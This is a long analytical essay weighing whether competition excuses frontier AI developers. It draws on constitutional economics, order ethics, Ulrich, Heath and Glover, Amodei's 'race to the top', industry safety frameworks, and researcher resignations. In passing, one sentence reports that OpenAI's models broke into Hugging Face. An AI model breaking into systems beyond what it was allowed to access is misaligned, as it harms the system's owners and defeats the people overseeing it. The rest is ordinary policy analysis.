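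Constitutional economists do not think harm caused by private firms is enough to justify regulation. Buchanan and Tullock compare a factory whose smoke soils the neighbors' laundry with a tax that people unwillingly pay for services to others. Both impose costs on people who did not agree to them. The tax can be worse, because the law protects property more clearly against neighbors than against the state. A person should support collective action only if its total cost, including the regulator's mistakes and the time spent negotiating, is lower than the cost of leaving firms alone.

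The same reasoning can also support strict rules. Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, quotes Buchanan's view that people accept limits on their own conduct mainly in exchange for limits on others. A developer that agrees to inspections with heavy penalties has made a trade, much as it does when it buys computer chips. But the test is whether everyone affected by the arrangement consents. Five companies could unanimously agree to share the risks of a fast race among themselves, but the millions of other people affected would not have consented. Schelling also warns in a footnote that the people organizing mutual restraint may be conspirators setting up a monopoly.

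### Bargaining from an unequal start

In the table of leader and follower, both firms would agree to a rule that preserves part of the lead, even without a side payment. The leader would get 65 points instead of 60, and the follower would get 25 instead of −20. Neither firm is forced to agree, and the leader stays ahead. Critics of constitutional economics think agreement between unequal parties usually has this result.

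In *Constitutional Contract* (1975), Buchanan imagines people without law who waste effort robbing each other and guarding their stores. They can all gain by agreeing to disarm. But if some are far stronger than others, the agreement may resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep slightly more than bare subsistence. According to Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, the political theorist Carole Pateman concluded that Buchanan's theory justifies and formalizes the subjection of the weak. Congleton, Buchanan's co-author, remarked that if the theory is compatible even with slavery, it gives little basis for calling any society illegitimate. Reform is also difficult on Buchanan's terms, because if every holder of existing rights must consent to a change, abolishing slavery requires the slaveowners' consent.

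Buchanan replied that he was explaining such arrangements, without approving of them. "We start from here," he wrote in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* (1975), because no other starting point exists. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, put the burden on the critics. Anyone who wants to impose a change without agreement needs some other measure of whether the change is legitimate, and people disagree about which measure to use. (This Vanberg is Georg, a political scientist.)

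Buchanan also thought that the stronger party sometimes has good reason to accept a smaller share. In his example, A would have 10 units and B would have 2 without law, but they have 15 and 7 after agreeing to disarm. Later, A comes to believe that the two are now equally strong and that each would have 6 if order broke down. A may then accept a new division of 13 to 9, because B might attack A's larger share but will respect the smaller one. A leading AI company could reason the same way if it expected to lose its lead or feared that the public would demand much harsher rules after an accident.

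This is a good answer for a leader that expects to decline, but not for one that is confident of pulling further ahead. Buchanan and Tullock conceded in 1962 that members of a dominant group would never, on economic grounds alone, choose rules that gave everyone else an equal say. Munger and Vanberg open their article with a remark by Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California: "The status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." Requiring unanimous consent would protect each AI developer from rules it disliked, but because the status quo in AI is the race, it would also let any one developer keep the race going for all the others and for the public.

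Meadowcroft proposes to repair the theory by adding a right of exit, so that an agreement counts as consensual only if the weaker party is free to leave. This works well for a small developer that has joined an industry body on bad terms, but it does little for the public, because nobody can leave a world with a dangerous model in it.

Even a rule that everyone would accept needs someone to design it and argue for it. Viktor Vanberg explains why self-interest seldom motivates people to do this. Good rules benefit everybody, including those who did nothing to bring them about, whereas a company that lobbies for a privilege keeps the gain. Brennan and Buchanan concluded that only some moral concern for the general interest could explain why anyone does the work, and Buchanan held that every citizen has a duty to take part in it. Although Buchanan's theory begins with self-interested people,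 it relies on at least a few who are willing to work on rules that help their rivals just as much.

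## The race to the top: one responsible firm can change the competition

Dario Amodei thinks a company can improve its rivals' behavior without waiting for a rule. Anthropic has tried to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top". He agrees with order ethicists that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom. But Homann expects the scrupulous firm to lose business until it lowers its standards or fails, whereas Amodei expects it to win recruits, customers and public trust, and its rivals to copy the practices that won them.

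In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that by a race to the top he means setting an example and letting "market-like forces" spread it, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand because many people act separately, which leads observers to underestimate their combined effect. If he is right, Anthropic makes other companies' models safer as well as its own.

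The two-firm example shows how strong these forces have to be. A firm that rushed while its rival was careful had an 80% chance of winning. If the careful firm's reputation attracted better engineers and more customers, rushing would give less of an advantage.

| Chance of winning by rushing past a careful rival | Payoff from rushing when the rival is careful (care brings 45) | Payoff from care when the rival rushes (rushing brings 20) | What the firm does |
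| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60 | 0 | Rushes in either case |
| 63% | 43 | 17 | Copies its rival |
| 55% | 35 | 25 | Is careful in either case |

Once a rushing firm's chance of beating a careful rival drops below 65%, a firm no longer wants to rush if its rival is careful. Below 60%, it prefers to be careful even if its rival rushes. The careful firm doesn't have to be the favorite, because at 55% rushing still gives a small edge, but too small to justify the extra danger. Reputation can then deter rushing as a fine would, without an authority to enforce it. In this example, though, it has to lower the rushing firm's chances by at least 15 percentage points before it changes either firm's choice.

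### Recruits who explain their choice

Amodei's favorite way for one company to influence others is recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks everyone who accepts an offer to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to join. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

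Field experiments suggest that people will give up money to work for a responsible employer. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List studied more than 1,100 job seekers and found that advertising the work as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. It also attracted more productive people. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano ran two experiments on online labor marketplaces. In one, workers who had learned about the employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less pay. In the other, the average effect was marginal, but the highest performers gave up the premium they would otherwise have demanded. The second result is more relevant to AI companies, which compete hardest for a small number of very good researchers. But these were short-term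 online jobs, very different from a research post that comes with stock worth millions.

Computer scientists at the start of their careers seem less idealistic. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six reasons for choosing a job. Of those who had applied to a company whose conduct worried them, only 55% said that learning more about it made them less likely to apply. The sample is small, and many respondents feared having no job at all, whereas a leading researcher with several offers can be choosier.

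Anthropic does well in the market for such people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* on figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. But Anthropic has more than doubled its research staff every year, and a company growing that fast will have many hires per departure whatever its ethics. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of stock in companies about to go public, and she doesn't list safety among the reasons. Anthropic hired 25% of the people who left DeepMind, and Meta, which was offering a lot of cash, hired 21%.

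Data from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, are similarly ambiguous. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to make the opposite move, but SignalFire's researchers attributed some of Anthropic's appeal to its being "the hot new startup".

The evidence is even weaker for the next step, in which rivals hear why they lost a candidate and change their practices. It comes mainly from Amodei, who has an interest in the story. He also prompts recruits to give this explanation, so a rival might reasonably discount it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what matters to recruits. He thinks the effects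 are usually good anyway. The misunderstanding could, for example, lead a company to improve its safety testing.

### What customers will pay for

Businesses want software that does what they tell it. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe have also made its models more reliable and controllable, which has helped it win large corporate customers. He calls Amodei's January 2026 essay partly a marketing message but does not doubt its sincerity. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, makes a similar point in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic were then both struggling with untrustworthy behavior in their models, and he expected that as soon as one found a fix, customers would press the other to find one too.

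Economists use the term "strategic corporate responsibility" for good conduct that raises a firm's profits. Such conduct is compatible with Homann's account of competition, since a firm that earns more by being careful sacrifices nothing. Amodei and the order ethicists therefore agree about reliability, and would agree about any other safeguard customers want enough to pay for.

They disagree about safeguards that mainly protect strangers, such as filters against biological weapons, because a bank that uses a model to read contracts has no reason to pay for them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that developers can have a profit motive for safety if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation. Customers can also make safety harder. Some businesses want zero data retention,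 which means the developer keeps no record of their prompts, although such records help it detect misuse. Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention and then reversed the decision. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until he resigned in the summer of 2026, cites this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) as a safety policy that gave way to competitive pressure.

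Consumers may reward a principled stand even when it does not make the product better for them. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. But the app is free to download, and a few days of high downloads don't show whether those users stayed or paid.

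The best argument that customer demand can improve safety more broadly is that safeguards for clients and safeguards for the public are hard to separate. A developer that learns to control a model for its corporate clients can use much of the same knowledge to stop the model from helping a terrorist. Profitable safety work would then lower the cost of protections that don't bring in revenue, though someone would still have to choose to build them.

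### Methods and policies that rivals copy

Research is the easiest thing for rivals to imitate. A company that publishes a safety technique saves them the cost of inventing it, and if the technique is cheap to run, they have little reason to refuse it. But if a filter adds 5% to the cost of every answer, rivals who copy the published design still have to pay that 5%. Some methods are also safer to keep secret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) contrasts research into the inner workings of models, which companies can publish with few worries, with some work on resisting attacks, which would teach attackers how to defeat the defense. Competition also gives companies reasons for secrecy. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and that researchers found it harder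 to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products.

Anthropic often cites its safety framework as proof that rivals follow a good example. Such a framework sets out how a developer will test for and respond to catastrophic risks, and many rivals did publish one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies using 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. So rivals copied the practice of publishing a framework much more readily than they copied the strongest provisions. Only Anthropic, for example, described in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer. The scores measure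 what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

Copying was also slow. Adler notes that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic with its own framework, a very long time in this industry. It is also hard to know how much of the copying was due to Anthropic. *Two Anthropics*, an August 2026 blog post, suggests shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks look alike. Most of them came after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and European and Californian law has since built on them. Still, some of Anthropic's critics believe the company made a difference. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, rejects its strategy but grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

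Imitation can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to models competitors have already released, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company releases a more dangerous model, the others can do the same without breaking their policies. Briefs described the same decline in his account of marginal morality.

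Embedded evaluators are a more recent test of this idea. In mid-September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its work. About two weeks later Anthropic and five other AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Google, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, and Amodei says it calls for similar steps across the industry. This looks like a race to the top, though the companies had other reasons to sign, since the White House was involved and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only two months before.

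### Reports that raise expectations

Amodei also hopes that detailed public analyses of risk will improve society's oversight of AI. A journalist or legislator who has read one company's report can ask why another company has not published the same. Stelling and colleagues think public scoring works similarly. When one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call it impractical. Earlier research also suggests that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly if their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

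This channel depends on readers judging reports by their quality rather than their length. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" used for decisions as important as pausing development, which leaves outsiders little to check. Being frank can also expose a company to criticism. Amodei complains that people accuse Anthropic of hype and "doomerism" when it informs the public about dangers, and a competitor that publishes less avoids at least that criticism.

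### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

Amodei admits to "a real tension", because a leading company can pull the others upward more strongly but also accelerates the field by staying ahead. Critics often say that a new model is "bad for race dynamics", but *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* faults this phrase for combining several mechanisms. Zarkesh believes Anthropic sped up the race in three separate ways: by advancing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on the outputs of American ones, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

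Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic takes part in a race to superintelligence to run its race to the top, and draws other companies into both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the "top" is inadequate, and he considers Anthropic's current standards "woefully inadequate". The framework scores give him some support, since every company could match the leader and still satisfy only a third of what Stelling and colleagues looked for. The tradeoff will look much better to someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that careful engineering can make the risks very small.

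The usual reply is that the race would go on anyway. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Many companies can build powerful AI, so if Anthropic withdrew, the industry might lose the good example without the other companies slowing down much. This is a reasonable argument for taking part but a weaker one for leading, because a company at the front sets the pace the others have to match. It is hard to say how much sooner the industry reached its present abilities because of Anthropic, since nobody can observe the same industry without it.

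Amodei's second reply is that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the responsible company is at the frontier. He said this to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in October, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei adds that these forces still work to some extent, but less powerfully, when the company is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes the footnote as an admission that Anthropic could do its good work from second place, or tied for first. He seems right, given the evidence about recruits and customers. Researchers want to work on very capable models and businesses want to buy them, but neither group needs the best model on the market, so Amodei's argument is a much stronger reason for Anthropic to keep up with its competitors than to pull ahead of them.

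Amodei can point to sacrifices. He told Calvin that Anthropic had adopted unusually strict biological safeguards, delayed its Mythos model, supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed things Anthropic had done to go faster, including signing computing deals worth $500 billion, setting up a team to design its own chips, and spending heavily on automating AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. That may be true, but it does not answer the charge that Anthropic's ordinary business speeds up the race.

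Zarkesh worries more about how the strategy affects people's judgment. If Anthropic's staff believe it is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and almost any compromise that helps do so can seem justified. They also have a reason to think badly of the rivals, because their own haste is harder to defend if the rivals share their concerns. He fears that this distrust has hampered cooperation. As an example of good faith, he cites OpenAI, which published its models' perplexity losses with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. These closely guarded figures show how well a model predicts text and how fast that ability is improving. Zarkesh concedes that a slowdown based on this measure might favor OpenAI, and he credits Anthropic with important precedents and real sacrifices. Because he is a former insider, his account is good evidence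 of how Anthropic's staff justify their decisions, but it is less certain evidence of those decisions' net effect on the world.

### Why Amodei also asks for rules

Anthropic could take only the first step of Amodei's September plan, the embedded evaluators, on its own, and he still called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. The next step, limits on the rate of progress, requires industry coordination and government help. In November he went further and outlined federal legislation. He thus concedes that one company's example does not reach every developer and does little to limit the rate of progress. Adler had argued in 2025 that a race to the top must come with "lifting up the floor", and he noted that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had never claimed otherwise.

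*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model in which each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In this model, an agreement like the White House accord can reduce risk, because audits lead developers to put more effort into safety, but it does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. The channels Amodei describes have the same limitation. A recruit can choose a company because it tests its models better, but a company that releases its models a year late will probably lose both recruits and customers.

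Amodei's call for rules is compatible with thinking that a single firm's efforts matter. A company that has worked with embedded evaluators can show legislators that the arrangement is workable, and it can find the problems before a law requires the practice of everyone. This fits Homann and Pies's view that firms should make affordable first moves and help write better rules. The remaining dispute is over how much safety the industry can expect before those rules exist.

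Dave Karpf doubts that the first moves amount to much without government penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to the comparison that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors have serious government penalties behind them. He also observes that Amodei is worried about the pace of AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. In a companion article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A leader has good reason to like a rule that preserves its lead, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had no such lead to protect, also responded favorably.

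In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a longtime critic of the AI companies, is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology on the grounds that one would do so more safely than competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". By that standard, Anthropic's lobbying matters at least as much as its filters. Calvin complained that the company had given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and in November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed.

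## Critics of economism: competition does not excuse the firm

Peter Ulrich, who taught business ethics at the University of St. Gallen, objected to the phrase "competition forces us" long before AI companies used it. In his main work, *Integrative Economic Ethics* (English edition 2008), he attacks the two errors of economism, which he calls determinism and reductionism. Determinists treat market pressure as a force of nature, and reductionists think that whatever the market produces is just, since everyone traded freely and gained by it. A manager who says "we had no choice" makes the first error, and one who says "our customers wanted it" makes the second.

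### Causes and reasons

The German word for the supposed force is *Sachzwang*, roughly "inherent necessity". In the chapter *'Inherent necessity' of competition?*, Ulrich (2008) argues that such necessity exists only under the laws of nature, where causes produce effects. People act for reasons, which they can always examine and reject. Suppose an AI company learns that its rival will release a model in March. The conclusion that it must release its own in February follows only if it has already decided that being first matters more than anything it could do with the extra weeks. If nobody examines that decision, Ulrich says, the constraint on the company is mental, not objective.

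Ulrich argues that competition compels only those who have already decided to make as much profit as they can. A printer "has to" accept a job he finds repugnant only if he is determined to take every profitable job and won't settle for a modest income. Ulrich accepts profit as one motive among several, but in a 1994 paper against Homann, *Integrative Wirtschaftsethik als kritische Institutionenethik* ("Integrative economic ethics as a critical ethics of institutions"), he objects to making it a principle. He thinks a firm that adopts this principle has dismissed everybody else's claims before hearing them (Ulrich, 1994).

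According to a review of *Integrative Economic Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ulrich accepts that competition makes ethical behavior too great a sacrifice for self-interested people, but he thinks people can change this. Some firms would fail if they did everything their critics asked, so he needs a way to decide how much to ask of them.

### What others can reasonably expect

Ulrich argues that a firm owes the self-restraint that others can reasonably expect of it, given their rights and its own legitimate interest in staying in business. A firm has no excuse if restraint would only reduce its profits. If restraint would ruin the firm, society should change the rules so that it can behave well and survive.

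In the two-firm example, a firm whose rival rushes gets 0 by being careful and 20 by rushing. Homann only needs to know that 20 is more than 0. Ulrich would also ask what the 0 stands for. He would excuse the firm if it meant bankruptcy, but not if it meant second place in a growing market with billions in revenue.

Filters that add 5% to costs are expensive but not ruinous, so by this standard a rival that can afford them has no good reason to go without. A year's delay is much harder to judge. Anthropic needs sales to cover its huge commitments to buy computing power, but it chose those commitments and could have foreseen that they would make slowing down more painful. If they excused the company, any firm could escape its duties by borrowing enough money. The debts still matter, though, because employees and lenders who had no say in the strategy would share the losses.

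Ulrich's standard does not settle such cases, and the company will usually be the first to apply it to its own conduct. An order ethicist would take that as a reason to write down a rule.

Like Homann, Ulrich wants good rules and expects firms to help bring them about. He is more suspicious than Homann of how they will do it, because a firm that puts profit above everything will lobby for profitable rules. One heading in the 1994 paper is the question of whether the framework of rules is the place of morality or "the continuation of business by other means".

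A firm also gives up much less by speaking up for a rule than by obeying one alone. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Two days later President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". On 17 September the newsletter writer Aldo Grech observed in *Dario Is Right* (2026) that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the proposal since. Three days of silence prove little, but either man could have defended the proposal without delaying a model.

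### Homann's reply, and a harsher critic

Homann objects that demands for self-restraint punish decent firms, since only decent firms heed them. Ulrich's standard of reasonable expectation partly answers this objection by limiting how much a firm must sacrifice. But a firm that gives up a little every year while its rivals give up nothing may fall far behind, even if each sacrifice is reasonable. Ulrich has no good answer to this cumulative problem except to change the rules before the firm falls too far behind.

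Homann, like Buchanan, tests rules by asking whether they would still work if everybody were selfish. Ulrich accepts this as a worst-case test, but he objects that Homann's theory turns the worst case into the ideal, so that a firm which thinks only of its own advantage under good rules is behaving exactly as it should. Ulrich wants people to decide first, as beings of equal dignity, what the economy is for, and then to use markets within the limits set by that purpose. The dispute stayed bitter for decades. In a later reply, Ulrich called Homann's way of classifying the theories in their field a symptom of a "deplorable state" of economic ethics in Germany's economics departments.

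Ulrich Thielemann goes further and attacks competition as a standard of justice. His *Wettbewerb als Gerechtigkeitskonzept* ("Competition as a concept of justice", 2010) criticizes two defenses of the market. The first is that any deal that benefits both sides is acceptable. Thielemann calls this an ethics without morality, which amounts to the right of the stronger. His point resembles the complaint that Buchanan's theory could justify a slavery contract. The second defense, which he calls neoliberal, relies on competition instead of exchange and holds that whoever wins by serving customers best has earned the prize. An AI company that says it deserves its lead because it built the better model is making this argument.

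In a review of *Wettbewerb als Gerechtigkeitskonzept*, the economist Hermann Sautter remarks that economists expect efficiency from competition, not justice. He reports that Thielemann expects nothing of ethical value from it. That view is hard to reconcile with the cheap and useful products that competing developers have given the public. But Thielemann's hostility to competition does draw attention to something Homann passes over quickly. The leading companies face competitive pressure and also put it on everyone else. Once they hurry, a developer that would have been content to work slowly has to consider hurrying too, though it never agreed to that.

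### Heath's middle position

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, asks more of firms than the law does but much less than Thielemann. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) he starts, like Homann, from the reason society lets firms pursue profit. In a market that works well, a firm can earn more only by offering something better or cheaper. Where there are what economists call market failures, it can also earn more by polluting its neighbors' air, hiding defects from buyers or shutting out competitors. Profit made in these ways does not show that the firm has served anybody, so the usual reason for allowing it does not apply.

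Lawmakers try to close off such profits, but they are slow, they know less than the firms do, and they cannot police everything. Heath concludes that a firm must not profit from a market failure even if the law has missed it. But he does not ask firms to be generous, to share their profits with the poor or to spare their competitors.

Applied to AI, Heath's position allows a developer to undercut a rival's prices and hire away its best engineers, however much the rival suffers. It does not allow the developer to switch off a filter against biological weapons to save 5%, because the saving comes from moving a risk onto strangers. Nor may the developer hide a worrying test result from its customers, or lobby against a law that would make it pay for the harm it does. An early release is more complicated, because customers get a better model sooner but outsiders carry more risk if the company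 has skipped tests to meet the date. By Heath's reasoning, the company may profit from being quick but not from skipping tests. This principle is clear but very difficult to apply to a real release schedule.

Heath does not require a firm to destroy itself. If every rival exploits the same market failure, a firm that refuses may lose its business and leave the strangers no safer. But he has good reason to be wary of firms that quickly conclude they are in this position. In a 2008 article on moral motivation in business, he drew on the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who argued that young offenders share most people's moral beliefs and get around them with stock excuses. Heath found the same excuses in business, including "everyone else is doing it", which is especially tempting in a competitive market because it is so often partly true.

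Thielemann rejects the whole vocabulary of market failure. In a review of a book by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, *Freiheitsverlust durch Marktversagen?* ("Loss of freedom through market failure?"), Thielemann (2025) complains that people who think in these terms blame society's troubles on too little competition and cannot see that competition itself is the deeper source. This objection is less serious for Heath's view because he counts harm to outsiders, as well as monopoly, as a market failure. Such harm includes most of what people fear from a race between AI developers.

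### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

A developer can grant everything Heath says about strangers and still argue that those strangers are better off with it in the race. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work to support his family, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with much more zeal. Someone who counts only consequences will tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, since the weapons research would become his own work.

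Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He separated the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter from the claim that somebody else would do the same thing anyway. To test the first, he imagined 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any one villager. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as its share of the total harm.

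An AI researcher can do the same calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with 1,000 researchers raises the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. Each researcher's share is a thousandth of a point, or 80,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Her resignation would save nobody if the company could hire someone just as good the next day, but it would save 800 lives in expectation if the company lost even 1% of her contribution. She also has to count her share of the benefits, and if she believes the company will cure diseases years earlier, the result may favor staying.

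Glover, who judged actions mainly by their consequences, took the excuse "someone else will do it" more seriously than "my part is too small". If a replacement is certain and will do exactly the same work, refusing achieves nothing directly. But both refusing and taking part can influence other people. Glover also considered the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies might rule the world but not through him, which a person can follow without knowing who will take the job.

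Unlike George, companies change how their rivals behave. Suppose a powerful model has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if the existing companies build it and a 10% chance if a more careful newcomer does. The newcomer joins the race and wins half the time.

| Chance of disaster if a rival wins, once the newcomer has joined | Overall chance of disaster | Compared with 15% before |
| --- | --- | --- |
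| 12%, because rivals copy its safeguards | 11% | 4 points lower |
| 15%, because rivals do not react | 12.5% | 2.5 points lower |
| 20%, because rivals hurry | 15% | No change |
| 24%, because rivals hurry a lot | 17% | 2 points higher |

A newcomer that is less likely to win has even more reason to worry about its effect on others. If its chance of winning is only one in five, it makes the world more dangerous once its rivals' risk rises above 16.25%.

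Amodei's answer to the question of replaceability mostly concerns the gap between 10% and 15%. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back, so when many companies can build powerful AI, how each of them does it matters enormously. This is a sound reason to prefer a careful developer to a careless one, but it doesn't show how the careless one will react to the competition. Zarkesh, who thinks Anthropic sped up the race, would presumably point to the bottom half of the table and Amodei to the top row, but nobody has measured which of them is right.

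Any company can also argue that it should join the race because it would be more careful than its rivals. According to Bengio, each American company claims that it alone would deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, and two equally careful companies that distrust each other will both join the race for the sake of safety.

### Talking a race into existence

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if there is no race yet. People who think they are in one see others as enemies, share less, and find it harder to discuss safety with them. Their rivals notice and start to hurry, which creates a real race.

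Talk makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game, an executive who keeps announcing that the others will never slow down can persuade everyone not to, even though they would all be better off slowing down together. The warning therefore applies best when the situation is less hopeless than the competitors believe. Ulrich, who had a similar worry about economics, quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt's remark that the disturbing thing about behaviorist theories was not that they were wrong but that they might turn out to be all too right.

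People can also go on acting as if they are in a race after it has ended. Scientists in the United States built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

AI researchers have reported something similar. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes felt there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Yoshua Bengio said in September 2026 that the companies admit their products carry catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

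Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known case against this fatalism in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She thought people worried about AI had dismissed a slowdown as impossible without trying very hard to achieve one. Societies have held back many technologies that some people wanted, including human cloning and several kinds of genetic research. She also doubted the comparison with an arms race, in which the winner is safer than the loser. If a powerful AI is likely to kill everyone, including its builders, building it first wins nothing. In a 2023 article for *Time*, she compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them considers sprinting, although the ice might break under them all, because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than someone else.

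The two-firm example supports her point about payoffs. If a firm thinks a disaster would be more than twice as bad as winning would be good, it no longer wants to rush past a careful rival. Her historical examples show that a slowdown is possible, but not that one developer can start it, because those slowdowns depended largely on laws, public revulsion or agreement among scientists. Karpf similarly writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but that new technologies develop toward what is profitable, and regulation can change what that is.

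### Those who leave

Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", and his post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In a post that the blogger paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*, he wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

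Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his stock there would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His account therefore shows how his colleagues justified their work, but it isn't evidence of any particular misconduct. Ulrich would have objected to "have to", but Coxon's resignation was the kind of choice that Ulrich says people always have.

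Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody involved believes they can stop alone without giving the lead to whoever worries least. But a shared belief that nobody can stop is different from being unable to stop. Coxon did not want to rely on conscience either, and suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities that would apply to everyone.

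A month later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, appealed to the companies' employees. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) rejects the arguments that the United States must get ahead of China and that each company must get ahead of the others. He writes that no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely, and he does not expect sufficient regulation in time. If he is right, "someone worse will build it" becomes a much weaker argument, because the careful developer's figure, 10% in the table, would be much closer to its rivals' 15%. He admits that for a long time he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

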